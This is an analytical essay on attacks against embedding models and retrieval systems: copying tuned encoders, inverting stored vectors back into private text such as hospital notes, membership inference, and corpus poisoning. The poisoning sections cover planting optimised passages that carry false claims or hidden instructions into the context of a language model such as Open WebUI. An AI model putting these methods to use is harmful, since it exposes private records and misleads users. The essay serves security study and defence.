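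Saka's results suggest that expert judgements still matter in law. Of the 3.4 million training pairs, 150,000 (4.4 per cent) came from legal professionals, and licensed attorneys checked them. Leaving out these pairs lowered the average score across 12 tests from 75.1 to 66.9. Some of the pairs were bar-examination questions, which one of the tests also uses, but this can't explain the whole 8.2-point drop. Even if the score on that test had fallen from 68.4 to zero, the average would have dropped by only 5.7 points.

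The figures should be read with caution because the average Saka gives for contracts is about four points higher than the scores on the three contract datasets imply. If the result is roughly right, a relatively small number of expert pairs improved the encoder in a way that millions of other pairs did not.

### Who could copy a tuned encoder

A thief who wants to copy an encoder's domain tuning has to query it with text from that domain. The web passages that Tamber and colleagues used might not be enough, since their copy of Cohere's encoder was far less accurate on some tasks unlike web search. A legal encoder copied from web passages could be weakest on legal questions, the only reason to steal it. Kanon 2, a legal encoder, leads Qwen3-Embedding-8B by only three points, so a copy that lost the usual six would be less accurate than Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

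A customer of the tuned service is much better placed to copy it. A law firm that pays for a legal encoder already sends it the firm's own documents and questions, and can keep the vectors that come back. A copy trained on these would be most accurate on the material the firm searches. More training data would also be cheap. At voyage-law-2's price of 12 cents per million tokens, vectors for as many passages as Saka used would cost about $145. His 150,000 human-curated pairs alone would cost $300,000 if experts charged $2 per pair.

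The firm could tune an open encoder on the same documents, but a copy of the provider's encoder might also pick up the effect of the provider's expert judgements, which the firm doesn't have. It is uncertain whether this would work, because there seems to be no published test of copying a domain-tuned text encoder from its vectors.

A competitor could collect judgments and legislation, but not a company's internal files. It may not be able to get the vectors either. Harvey, for example, built its encoder for its own search system, so users presumably see cases and answers rather than embeddings. Someone who obtained a copy of such an encoder might be able to detect whether a particular record was in the tuning data, but that harms the people in the records more than the provider's business.

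### Stealing a medical model without X-rays

A thief may not need real domain data. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025), Shen, Zhuang and colleagues copied CheXagent, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, by sending it altered pictures of everyday things. Their attack, ADA-Steal, started with 500 such pictures and used 1,500 queries in all.

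Ordinary pictures tend to get repetitive reports with few signs of disease, which teach the copy little. So after a first round of training, an open language model writes descriptions of normal and abnormal chest X-rays. The thief then alters each picture so that the half-trained copy becomes more likely to produce one of these descriptions. If *X* is the picture, *Y* the desired report and *L* the copy's error in producing it, a standard form of the alteration is

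$$X'=X-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_X L(X,Y)\bigr)$$

where *ε* limits how much each pixel changes. The thief sends the altered picture to the target and trains the copy on the report that comes back. In one case, CheXagent described an enlarged heart and low lung volumes in an altered picture of a mushroom.

Shen and colleagues tested the copies on two collections of real chest X-rays. The scores below measure how well the medical findings in each report match those in the reference report:

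| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, the target | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| General open model before the theft | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The same model, trained on answers to unaltered pictures | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| The same model after ADA-Steal | 15.6 | 19.4 |
| Copy with CheXagent's own architecture after ADA-Steal | 18.7 | 25.8 |

The general model reached about three quarters of the target's score. The copy in the last row came closer, but it started from CheXagent itself, with only the language part reset to its state before medical training. A real thief would be unlikely to have that advantage.

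*From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as producing a copy that outperforms its target, but the copy did so only with a second, weaker target, Med-Flamingo, and only on measures of wording. On medical findings, the copy scored 1.2 and Med-Flamingo scored 2.7.

Starting from real X-rays produced a worse copy than starting from everyday pictures. Shen and colleagues attribute this to distortion from the alterations, so the result doesn't show that a thief with unaltered X-rays would do badly. A copy trained on random noise learned nothing useful.

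This attack trains on written reports rather than vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about encoders, but it suggests that a shortage of medical images does little to protect a medical model. Someone copying a legal text encoder could probably get suitable queries more easily by asking a language model to write legal questions and passages. That wouldn't work for an internal code like PHX-121, which an outside language model is unlikely to produce.

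### Weights or relevance data

Relevance data is usually the scarce asset in domain tuning. It consists of real questions from people in the field, with expert judgements about which documents answer them. Open encoders are free and make good starting models, and tuning one takes a few GPU-hours. In fields where keywords or a language model can supply good enough judgements, relevance data isn't very scarce either. It is likely to be most valuable in areas like case law, where relevance depends on professional knowledge.

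Extracting the encoder gives the thief some of the effect of those judgements but not the judgements themselves. When a better open encoder appears, the owner can tune it on the same annotated questions, while the thief has only a copy of the old one. The thief could use that copy to label training data for the new encoder, but the copy's mistakes would limit the result, just as a weak cross-encoder's would. Someone who stole the annotated questions could tune every later open encoder on them without querying the provider.

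## Using a stolen encoder against private data

An attacker who obtains a company's stored vectors can often turn them back into text, especially if the texts are short. This attack, called embedding inversion, works best when the attacker can run the encoder that produced the vectors. But attackers rarely need to steal that encoder, because they can usually buy vectors from the same service or, if the encoder is open, download it. A stolen copy is most useful when the encoder is private or withdrawn, or when the attacker wants to hide the work from the provider.

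### Recovering a text from its vector

Many companies hand their vectors to other firms. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes customers of hosted vector databases who upload only the vectors and keep the texts. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a finding that even vectors marked as deleted stay in a common type of search index, and can still be inverted, until the owner rebuilds the index.

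Someone who has a stolen vector *e* wants the text whose own vector, under the encoder *φ*, comes closest to it:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\ \cos(\phi(x),e)$$

An attacker can't try every text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>143</sup> texts of 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues' method, vec2text, starts with a language model trained on millions of texts and their vectors. This model writes a first guess from the stolen vector alone, and the attacker embeds the guess with the same encoder. A second model, the corrector, then rewrites the guess using the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which reproduced the method. The attacker embeds the new version and repeats the process.

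In one example, the text was a one-sentence biography of the artist Nabo Gass, which gives his birth date as "25 August, 1954" and his birthplace as Ebingen:

| Guess | Birth date | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine with the stolen vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
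| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The last correction added only a comma. The cosine similarity had already reached 0.99 with both the day and the town wrong, so the attacker needs a very precise encoder to get such details right.

Vec2text works better if the attacker keeps several guesses in play and continues each round with those closest to the stolen vector, a technique called beam search. These are the percentages of texts that Morris and colleagues recovered exactly:

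| Encoder and text | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR (open), Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, web passages, about 32 tokens | 0.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| The same OpenAI encoder, about 81 tokens | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The well-known 92 per cent rate of exact recovery comes from short texts similar to the training data. Exact recovery is much rarer for longer texts, although the attacker still gets many of the words. On search collections whose texts averaged about 128 tokens, the overlap between recovered and original words was between 51 and 65 out of 100. Search systems often store passages at least that long, such as a page of a report, and these are less exposed than a stored chat message or search query.

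Partial recovery can still be harmful. Morris and colleagues also tested the method on 32-token extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had inserted fake patient names. It recovered 26 per cent of the extracts exactly but 89 per cent of the full names. Its first guesses recovered only 11 per cent of the names, and the rest came from repeatedly querying the encoder.

### Results on newer paid encoders

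Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied vec2text to two newer paid encoders and the older open encoder GTR. They used 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Text | text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | mistral-embed (Mistral) | GTR (open) |
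|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The GTR scores are far below the 92 per cent of 2023, but this doesn't mean that inversion has become harder, because Elaasar and Lopes ran at most five rounds without beam search and took their training passages and test texts from different sources. A more thorough attacker would probably recover more from all three encoders.

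For health-related text, Elaasar and Lopes used requests to a language model that contained words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not patient records. Many such requests begin in the same way, so a language model can guess the opening without learning anything from the vector. They ran no test without the vector, so nobody can tell how much such guessing helped. The lower scores for paraphrases of the general instructions also suggest that familiar wording may matter.

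The paper reports results from one inversion model per encoder, without margins of error, so the ranking of the three encoders could depend partly on chance. The ranking also doesn't show that paid encoders reveal more than open ones, since GTR was the only open encoder and is several years old. The results do show that hiding an encoder's weights doesn't protect the texts behind its vectors, because the attacker needed only the access to the encoder that any paying customer gets.

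### When the service still answers queries

Vec2text depends on querying the encoder during the attack. Morris and colleagues compared a corrector given the vector of each guess with one given only the guess's text. After 50 rounds without beam search, the corrector given vectors recovered 52.0 per cent of texts exactly, compared with 4.2 per cent for the one given only text.

Later methods need less preparation but still query the encoder. Raelijohn and colleagues explain that ZSInvert uses a general language model to write candidate texts and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the stolen vector. It then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects the best candidates. The attacker doesn't have to train a separate inversion model for each encoder.

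Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, argue that searches of this kind take too many queries, while methods based on alignment depend on leaked texts from the right field. Their own method also has a language model propose sentences, but it scores them with an encoder that the attacker runs locally. The service's answers to some of the sentences provide pairs of vectors, from which the attacker calculates a linear map between the local encoder's space and the target's. If the rows of *A* are the local vectors and the rows of *B* the target's, the standard formula for this calculation, ridge regression, is

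$$W=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top B$$

The term *λI* keeps the map stable when there are few pairs, and the attacker recalculates the map as more answers arrive. The attacker thus builds a rough substitute for the target during the attack, from an encoder that can be downloaded for free. A stolen copy of the target would serve the same purpose, perhaps with fewer queries.

An attacker who has bought a paid encoder's vectors for the MS MARCO passages to train vec2text can reuse them to train a copy of the encoder, for at most about $200 of additional computer time. Elaasar and Lopes trained their inversion models on these passages, and Tamber and colleagues used them to copy paid encoders.

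The money a copied encoder saves depends on how many records the attacker wants to invert. Morris and colleagues tried beam search with up to eight guesses. If each guess produces eight new versions, the attacker needs 64 vectors per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds. For a 32-token text, that is about 102,000 tokens, or 1.3 cents at the price of OpenAI's larger encoder. Inverting a thousand records would cost $13 in queries, and inverting a million would cost about $13,000. A copy that costs $286 to make would pay for itself only after more than 20,000 records.

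Secrecy is a better reason to use a stolen encoder. Without one, the attacker has to send each guess to the provider from an account it can identify, and the guesses get closer to the stolen text as they improve. A copy runs on the attacker's own machine, so the provider sees only the earlier purchase of vectors for ordinary web passages and can't stop the attack by closing the account.

The copy may not be accurate enough to confirm a guess, though. Vec2text confirms a correct guess when its vector matches the stolen vector, but the copy's vector for the right text differs slightly from the original encoder's. In the Nabo Gass example, a guess with the wrong day and town had a cosine of 0.99, so a small error in the copy could leave the attacker unsure when to stop. The copy might still guide the corrections well, because its errors are probably similar for nearly identical texts. Morris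 and colleagues suggested training an "imitation embedding model" to save queries but did not test one. An attacker could use the copy for most of the search and send only the last few guesses to the service.

With the weights, an attacker can also compute gradients, which a paid service doesn't return. Gradients show how a small change to the input would move the vector. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier attack that used a model's weights to recover nearly 100 per cent of the text. But that attack started from a separate vector for each word, which reveals much more than one vector for a whole passage. Gradients might make inversion faster, but this result is weak evidence that they would make it much more accurate.

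### With a few leaked texts

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) showed that when a leak contains some texts together with their vectors, an attacker can use these pairs to invert other vectors without querying the target. The attacker first trains a language model to turn the vectors of a freely available encoder back into text. This needs only public text, and the paper used 150,000 samples. The attacker then uses the leaked pairs to fit a linear map, as in the alignment described earlier, but from the target's space into the attacker's. To invert a new vector, the attacker applies the map and gives the result to the language model.

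Chen and colleagues measured success with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the length of the texts. If the original is "the patient takes lithium every day" and the reconstruction is "the patient takes aspirin every day", five of the six words match in order, so the score is 83 out of 100 even though the reconstruction names the wrong drug.

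With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on vectors from each of two OpenAI encoders. Vec2text, trained on the same amount of data, scored below 20 on four open encoders. If the service still answers queries, the attacker can buy the 1,000 pairs instead of needing a leak.

Chen and colleagues also claim partial success with a single leaked pair, but this is much less convincing, since the score was about 10 and random vectors scored 7. The score was so low because, with one pair, the usual solution maps every vector to a multiple of the attacker's own vector for the leaked text. The language model therefore receives almost no information about which text to reconstruct. With 30 pairs the score was above 20, which is more meaningful.

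A perfect copy would have limited value here. Chen and colleagues' language model scored 41 on vectors mapped using a free encoder, and 54 on vectors from the attacker's own encoder, which needed no map. Replacing the map with a perfect copy would therefore raise the score to about 54 at most, unless the attacker also used a better inversion model.

### With no queries and a trained surrogate

Huang and colleagues studied an attacker who has several thousand leaked pairs of texts and their vectors but cannot query the target. The attacker trains a surrogate copy of the target rather than mapping the stolen vectors into another space. The surrogate is an open encoder with fixed weights, followed by a linear layer trained to produce the target's vectors.

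If *E<sub>P</sub>* contains the target's vectors for *N* leaked texts and *E<sub>S</sub>* the surrogate's, the training loss is

$$L=\text{MSE}(E_P,E_S)+\frac{1}{N^2}\|Q_P-Q_S\|_F^2$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the vectors. The tables *Q<sub>P</sub>* and *Q<sub>S</sub>* contain the cosines between all pairs of texts, so the other term penalises the surrogate for getting the relationships between texts wrong. That term alone wouldn't be enough, since rotating all the surrogate's vectors would leave the cosines unchanged. As in vec2vec, the training also includes a network that learns to tell the surrogate's vectors from the target's. The attacker then embeds a large public collection with the surrogate and uses the results to train a language model to turn vectors back into text.

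With 8,000 leaked pairs from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the attack using a surrogate had a ROUGE-L score of 22 on Wikipedia text, compared with 14 for a model trained on the leaked pairs alone. The score rose from 11 to 20 on movie reviews and from 6 to 13 on news. These are large relative gains, but the recovered text still lacks most of the original wording. ALGEN scored 41 on the same encoder with 1,000 pairs. The two methods were tested on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that training a surrogate works better than alignment.

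To measure the surrogate's quality, Huang and colleagues also let the attacker use the real encoder to create the training data. Their "stealing rate" is the score with the surrogate divided by the score with the real encoder. It was about 50 per cent with 2,000 leaked pairs and over 70 per cent with 8,000. On the Wikipedia text, the surrogate matched the real encoder at 16,000 pairs. This is some of the best evidence that an accurate copy helps with inversion, because it shows how much the attacker loses by using a poor one.

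Much of the benefit still comes from the free encoder. In a test on another target with 8,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity between original and reconstructed texts was 0.33 without a surrogate and 0.49 with the full method. Using the free encoder as the surrogate, without extra training to imitate the target or the network that compares the vectors, raised the similarity to 0.41, half of the total improvement.

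The most alarming results concern hospital notes. Huang and colleagues assumed a leak of 4,000 notes and reconstructed the opening sentences of others. These are the percentages of details they recovered:

| Detail | With the surrogate | Leaked pairs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98.8 | 7.8 |
| Sex | 99.5 | 94.7 |
| Disease | 79.1 | 19.4 |
| Symptom | 79.5 | 22.2 |
| Medical history | 65.4 | 17.5 |

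An attacker without a surrogate could already identify the patient's sex from nearly every note, so the surrogate is useful for recovering the other details. The notes' opening sentences follow a standard pattern of age, sex and complaint, which makes them easier to reconstruct than most text.

In the published examples, the reconstructions differ from the originals only by one or two synonyms, such as "past" for "history" or "worsening" for "increasing". Huang and colleagues enlarged the leaked set with altered versions of its texts, and the reconstructions closely resemble such alterations. If any of the test notes were also in the leaked set, the results would greatly overstate the risk to other notes.

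### Private and withdrawn encoders

A stolen copy of a hospital's private encoder matters if the attacker obtains private vectors after losing access to the encoder. The attacker must have received vectors from the encoder to copy it, but while they can still query it, they don't need a copy to invert the private vectors.

Suppose a contractor works with the hospital's encoder for a month and keeps the vectors it returns for harmless texts. If the hospital's vector database leaks a year later, the contractor can use a copy of the encoder, trained on those saved vectors, for the correction rounds of vec2text. The contractor could instead align an open encoder with the same vectors, but that would probably be less precise if the hospital had tuned its encoder heavily.

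A withdrawn commercial encoder poses a similar risk. An attacker might not need to have been a customer to copy one of Cohere's, because Cohere published its vectors for MS MARCO. Anyone with that dataset could train a copy even after Cohere stopped offering the encoder. The dataset alone would be enough to train vec2text's first guess. The copy would supply the feedback for later rounds, without which exact recovery stayed close to 4 per cent in Morris and colleagues' comparison. So customers who still hold old vectors can't assume the vectors are safe just because nobody can query the encoder any more.

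### Open encoders give the attacker the exact model

If a company uses an open encoder, anyone who steals its vectors can download the model that produced them. This gives the attacker perfect feedback, gradients and unlimited queries without the provider's knowledge, which is more than a stolen copy offers. The spread of good open encoders therefore makes private data easier to attack without stealing the model.

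Some of the preparation is also public. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports recovering text with 81.3 per cent accuracy from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B vectors and 78.5 per cent from those of Google's open EmbeddingGemma-300m. These figures probably count individual tokens, so they aren't comparable with the percentages of whole texts above. Each inversion model had only about 78 million trainable parameters and was trained on two million texts. Once trained, it works without access to the encoder, and demonstration code is free to download.

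The exact model also lets an attacker test specific guesses. Suppose a leaked database contains vectors of short personnel notes that differ only in the employee's name and the reason for sick leave. With 10,000 employees and 100 possible reasons, the attacker can embed all million possible notes and look for a cosine of almost exactly 1 with a stored vector. A paid encoder also allows this, for about $2.60 if each note has 20 tokens. With a copy, the right note would score slightly less than 1, and a note with a similar name might score just as high.

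Even if a company keeps its choice of encoder secret, an attacker can often identify it from the documents that a search returns. Raelijohn and colleagues tested a method that needs neither the order nor the scores of these documents. They used 13 open encoders and 7,433 questions that a language model generated about the documents. A single question was enough to identify the system's encoder if none of the other 12 returned the same set of documents. This was true of 1,249 questions (17 per cent) when the system returned three documents, and of 4,547 (61 per cent) when it returned five. An attacker can also combine questions that each rule out only some encoders, so on average a few questions chosen at random were enough.

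Deliberately odd queries worked even better. Raelijohn and colleagues wrote 11 random strings, 11 instructions and 11 questions about the system itself, and all 33 identified the encoder. They also tried this on AnythingLLM, an open retrieval-augmented generation system, with three possible encoders. Its language model generally refused to answer random strings, but the system still showed the retrieved documents, and the attacker needed only those. When the search system hid documents with a cosine similarity below 0.5, none of the 33 odd queries worked, but 580 of the generated questions still did.

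Their results with a reranker are less convincing. They report that adding one raised the number of successful questions from 1,249 to 1,860 with three documents, but the test only checked whether the 12 wrong encoders gave different results from the system's. The right encoder always gives the same results as a system without a reranker, but it might not match a system with one, because the reranker changes which documents reach the top three. An attacker who didn't know about the reranker could then rule out all 13 encoders, including the right one.

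Raelijohn and colleagues did not test paid encoders. The same comparison should work on them, since an attacker can buy vectors for the documents, but only if the encoder is on the attacker's list. If a company has tuned its own encoder and kept it private, the attacker could learn only that none of the listed encoders fits. The method also assumes that the documents are public, so it is a greater threat to the private queries of people who search Wikipedia or medical journals than to a company's internal files.

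A company that runs an open encoder itself doesn't have to send its texts to a provider, where they could leak, so a paid encoder isn't always safer. But the company also loses the small protection of a provider that can notice and block an attack. For most companies, who can access the stored vectors probably matters more than which encoder produced them.

### Finding out whether a record was used in training

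In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership can itself be sensitive if, for example, all the training images came from patients with the same disease. The attacker must already have the record and doesn't try to reconstruct it.

EncoderMI, an attack published in 2021, targets image encoders that learn to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same picture. They tend to do this slightly better for pictures they have trained on. The attacker makes *n* altered versions of a picture and calculates the average cosine between their vectors:

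$$m(x)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\bigl(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\bigr)$$

As a hypothetical example, if training pictures typically scored 0.95 and others 0.85, a score of 0.94 would suggest that the picture was in the training data. The gap is probably much smaller for an encoder that has seen an enormous number of pictures only a few times each. Domain tuning on a small private collection is riskier because the encoder may see the same records many times. For text, a sign that a pair was in the training data might be an unusually high cosine similarity between a question and the passage that the encoder learned to match with it.

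There seems to be no published test of whether a copy preserves this signal, but there are good reasons to doubt that it does. A copy trained on the target's vectors for the thief's own texts or pictures reproduces the target's general behaviour, whereas membership inference depends on small irregularities around specific training records that the thief probably never queried. Tamber and colleagues' copies were much less accurate on some kinds of text outside their training data, so they are unlikely to reproduce these irregularities there.

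Testing a copy might even identify the wrong records as training data. StolenEncoder also trains the copy on altered versions of the thief's own pictures, so those pictures would get high scores, as if they had been in the target's training data. An attacker who can query the target would do better to test the record on it directly, which takes only a few queries.

Raelijohn and colleagues mention a different attack, which tests whether a document is in the database that a system searches. If the system shows its sources, an attacker can try searching for a distinctive sentence from the document and checking whether the document comes back. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the encoder or any knowledge of it.

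## Using a stolen encoder to build adversarial inputs

An attacker can write passages that a search system ranks far higher than it should, and a copy of the system's encoder should help prepare them. The repaired fourth premise holds that an encoder anyone can download would help just as much. No published experiment seems to compare the two on the same target. The indirect evidence mostly favours the premise, because open encoders work well as stand-ins for the target's encoder when an attacker prepares fluent passages or pictures. A copy could still be better for attacks that exploit one encoder's peculiarities, although an attacker can also prepare those by querying the paid service.

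### How a surrogate guides the attack

An adversarial input is a text or picture designed to make a model produce a wrong result. In search, the attacker usually wants an advertisement, a false claim or a hidden instruction to appear in the results for other people's queries. Adding such passages to the collection being searched is called corpus poisoning. The attacker doesn't need to break into the system if it indexes sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia or Reddit.

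Other vector stores have the same weakness. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (2026) lists attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents and on semantic caches. A semantic cache reuses an earlier answer when a new query is similar enough to an old one, so a planted entry can reach other users.

The attacker starts with a sample *Q* of the queries that they expect people to send. If *s* is the surrogate, the ideal adversarial passage is

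$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\bigl(s(q),s(a)\bigr)$$

The best vector for an adversarial passage points in the average direction of the queries it targets. Suppose two queries about the same topic have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A passage at (0.89, 0.45) has a cosine of 0.89 with both. If the best genuine document for each query has a cosine of 0.85, the adversarial passage ranks first for both. If the second query were (−0.6, 0.8), the best passage vector would have a cosine of only 0.45 with each query and would rank below the genuine documents. One passage can therefore cover a narrow topic, but an attack on all subjects needs many passages.

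Finding text with the right vector is the hard part. The attacker can use the surrogate's weights to compute gradients and concentrate on the few changes to the text that look promising. Without the weights, the attacker has to try many more changes.

An adversarial passage built on one encoder may also work on a hidden target because most encoders place related texts close together. But each encoder also has peculiarities, such as placing a particular meaningless string of words near many questions. A passage that depends on these will probably fail on another encoder.

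The formula compares the surrogate's vectors only with each other, so rotating its whole vector space doesn't change the result. A copy shares the target's coordinates, which is its main advantage in searching stored vectors but doesn't help here. Aligning an open encoder with the target wouldn't help either. A copy is a better surrogate than an open encoder only if it also reproduces the target's peculiarities.

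### Attacks by someone who has the weights

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this attack on five open encoders in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They used training questions from Natural Questions to build adversarial passages of 50 tokens, added these to the dataset's 2.6 million genuine passages, and measured how often at least one reached the top 20 results for new questions. One adversarial passage was enough for 84 per cent of questions with Contriever, but for no more than 1 per cent with the other four encoders. Fifty passages were enough for 19 to 81 per cent of questions with those four, and 500 were enough for at least half with every encoder.

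Fifty passages prepared for Contriever on Natural Questions also reached the top 20 results for 94 per cent of queries in a different collection, made up of financial questions and answers. Zhong and colleagues then made each passage begin with a false claim about the government spraying chemicals from aircraft. Ten of these passages reached the top 20 for 60 per cent of questions.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, developed a stronger attack called GASLITE and used it to manipulate search rankings. Each adversarial passage begins with the message the attacker wants people to read, followed by text that GASLITE optimises. One such ending, for queries about Harry Potter, was "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies".

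They poisoned the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO and tested nine small encoders, then added three with newer designs. When the attacker knew the exact query, one GASLITE passage reached the top ten every time with all twelve. The table shows some of their other results, as percentages of queries with at least one of the attacker's passages in the top ten. In the last two columns, the attacker had not seen the test queries:

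| Encoder | One known query, copied into the passage | Queries on one topic, ten GASLITE passages | Queries on any subject, 100 GASLITE passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96 | 100 | 94 |
| Arctic-Embed | 90 | 79 | 19 |
| E5 | 59 | 70 | 10 |
| GTR | 57 | 45 | 3 |
| MiniLM | 33 | 38 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 100 | 43 | not tested |

On average across the nine original encoders, ten GASLITE passages reached the top ten results for 61 per cent of queries on a topic, compared with 16 per cent for Zhong and colleagues' method. Contriever is far more vulnerable than the other encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that researchers often test attacks on it, which can make search systems in general look weaker than they are.

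The first column gives a baseline for judging later attacks, because copying a known query into the passage requires no surrogate. This put the passage in the top ten for at least a third of the queries with every encoder in the table. With the Qwen encoder, it ranked the passage first for 98 per cent of queries, slightly more often than GASLITE did. But when the attacker knew only the topic, filling the passages with sample queries worked for only about 1 per cent of new queries on average.

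In a more realistic test, Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted an invented phone brand. They added 200 passages praising real phones to the collection, then ten praising the invented one. Without optimisation, those ten never reached the top ten results for new questions from people choosing a phone. When optimised with GASLITE, they reached the top ten for 76 per cent of the questions, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone, which appears in 115,000 passages.

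Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked Open WebUI, a chat application that can answer questions from a user's own documents. They loaded it with the seven Harry Potter books and inserted ten passages calling Harry self-absorbed into the first book. They reused these passages unchanged from the earlier experiment, so they had not tailored them to the books or to the 20 test questions. At least one passage reached the language model for 65 per cent of the questions, and 35 per cent of the answers were negative about Harry. Without the optimised text, the same message reached the language model for 5 per cent of the questions and never changed an answer.

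Open WebUI uses the open encoder MiniLM by default, so the attackers had the exact weights. Anyone attacking a system built on an open encoder has the same advantage, and can often identify the encoder from the documents a search returns. A stolen copy could matter only when the target system uses a paid or private encoder.

### Passages that work on only one encoder

GASLITE-style passages transfer poorly between encoders. Zhong and colleagues tested passages built for one encoder on others. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of attacks succeeded between similar encoders, such as Contriever and a version of it tuned on MS MARCO, and none succeeded between different families. They concluded that it would be difficult to attack a system with unknown weights this way.

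Ben-Tov and Sharif also found transfer "generally limited", except within model families. Passages prepared for Contriever worked on its tuned version, and passages transferred between E5 and Arctic-Embed, whose developers had started from E5. Transfer was weakest for passages meant to match queries on any subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif may have found more transfer than Zhong and colleagues because their attack was stronger. They had not designed it to transfer, so a modified version might do better.

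These results are the best argument for stealing an encoder. If passages prepared on one open encoder rarely fool another, they will probably rarely fool a paid one. Ben-Tov and Sharif list extraction as one way an attacker could get a target's weights. But extraction produces a new model with similar outputs, and its weights may differ considerably from the original's.

The optimised passages transferred between encoders that shared part of their training history. A BERT-based copy of Cohere's encoder might also share some with its target, since Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere started from BERT too. Their copy of OpenAI's encoder probably has no common origin with its target, so it resembles the target only in what it learned from the vectors for web passages and search queries. That copy could match the target closely on ordinary text but differ on optimised passages, which are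 often near-gibberish. Nobody has checked whether the two agree on such text.

An attacker can also get a good surrogate from the provider. Voyage AI's free nano model shares a vector space with its paid encoders, so it may share more of their quirks than an unrelated open encoder does. There seems to be no published test of whether adversarial passages built with nano also work against the larger models.

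### Fluent passages transfer better

Several attacks from 2026 use a language model to write readable passages instead of searching for strings of tokens. These passages work on many encoders, including ones the attacker never used.

*VerTox* (2026) trains a small language model to write passages, rewarding it when a single open search model, SimLM-base, ranks them highly. The passages also worked on several other systems, including Cohere's paid embeddings. All of these were better at search than SimLM-base, so the surrogate doesn't have to be as good at search as the target.

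On BGE-base, an open encoder, the average success rates over eight collections were:

| How the attacker made the passages | Success on BGE-base |
|---|---|
| HotFlip, an older gradient method | 0.00 |
| Asking an ordinary language model (Qwen3, 8 billion parameters) | 0.54 |
| VerTox with a smaller Qwen3 model (0.6 billion) | 0.76 |
| VerTox with a Gemma 2 model (2 billion) | 0.82 |

The passages from HotFlip, the method Zhong and colleagues based their attack on, failed again. An ordinary language model succeeded more than half the time without special training, and training it against a mediocre open surrogate added 22 to 28 points. A better surrogate, whether a stolen copy or a stronger open encoder, could therefore raise the best result by at most 18 points.

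Using several surrogates also helps attacks work against more systems. *Confundo* (2026), which trains a language model in a similar way, compared training with one open encoder to training with three. Training with one raised success mainly against systems that used the same encoder. Training with all three also raised it against other systems, presumably because a passage that works on three encoders depends less on the quirks of any one.

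Confundo's passages reached the results almost every time with every search method tested, including BM25. BM25 matches keywords and doesn't use vectors, so the passages must have succeeded there by containing the right words rather than by exploiting a weakness in an encoder. BM25 had retrieved none of the passages that Zhong and colleagues prepared for Contriever in 2023. The newer passages seem to succeed largely because they are about the query, so any good search system should retrieve them. An attacker doesn't need to know a target's peculiarities to write such passages.

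*SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that its passages, also prepared on a surrogate, reached the top ten for 64.7 per cent of queries on average across five other search models. The best result was 72.8 per cent with DPR, an older encoder similar to the surrogate. The attack changed 34 to 44 per cent of the final answers, according to a language model used as a judge. The paper cautions that this is evidence of transfer from a surrogate, not a full test against a hidden system. Some of the success may come simply from the passages being on topic, as with copying the query.

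How much a surrogate matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a false answer to a particular question can write a relevant passage and refine it on open encoders. Promoting an unrelated message across a whole topic requires exploiting the target encoder's quirks, and there is much weaker evidence that such attacks transfer between encoders.

### Querying the target instead of copying it

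An attacker can learn how a paid encoder reacts to an input by querying it. *TROPT* (2026) describes an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small that used only the vectors the service returned. The attack added ten passages to MS MARCO and targeted queries about Harry Potter. A similar attack on the open encoder E5 could use its weights. Both success rates were between 72 and 76 per cent, so lacking the weights does not seem to have been a serious obstacle. But the attacks targeted different encoders, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the weights helped.

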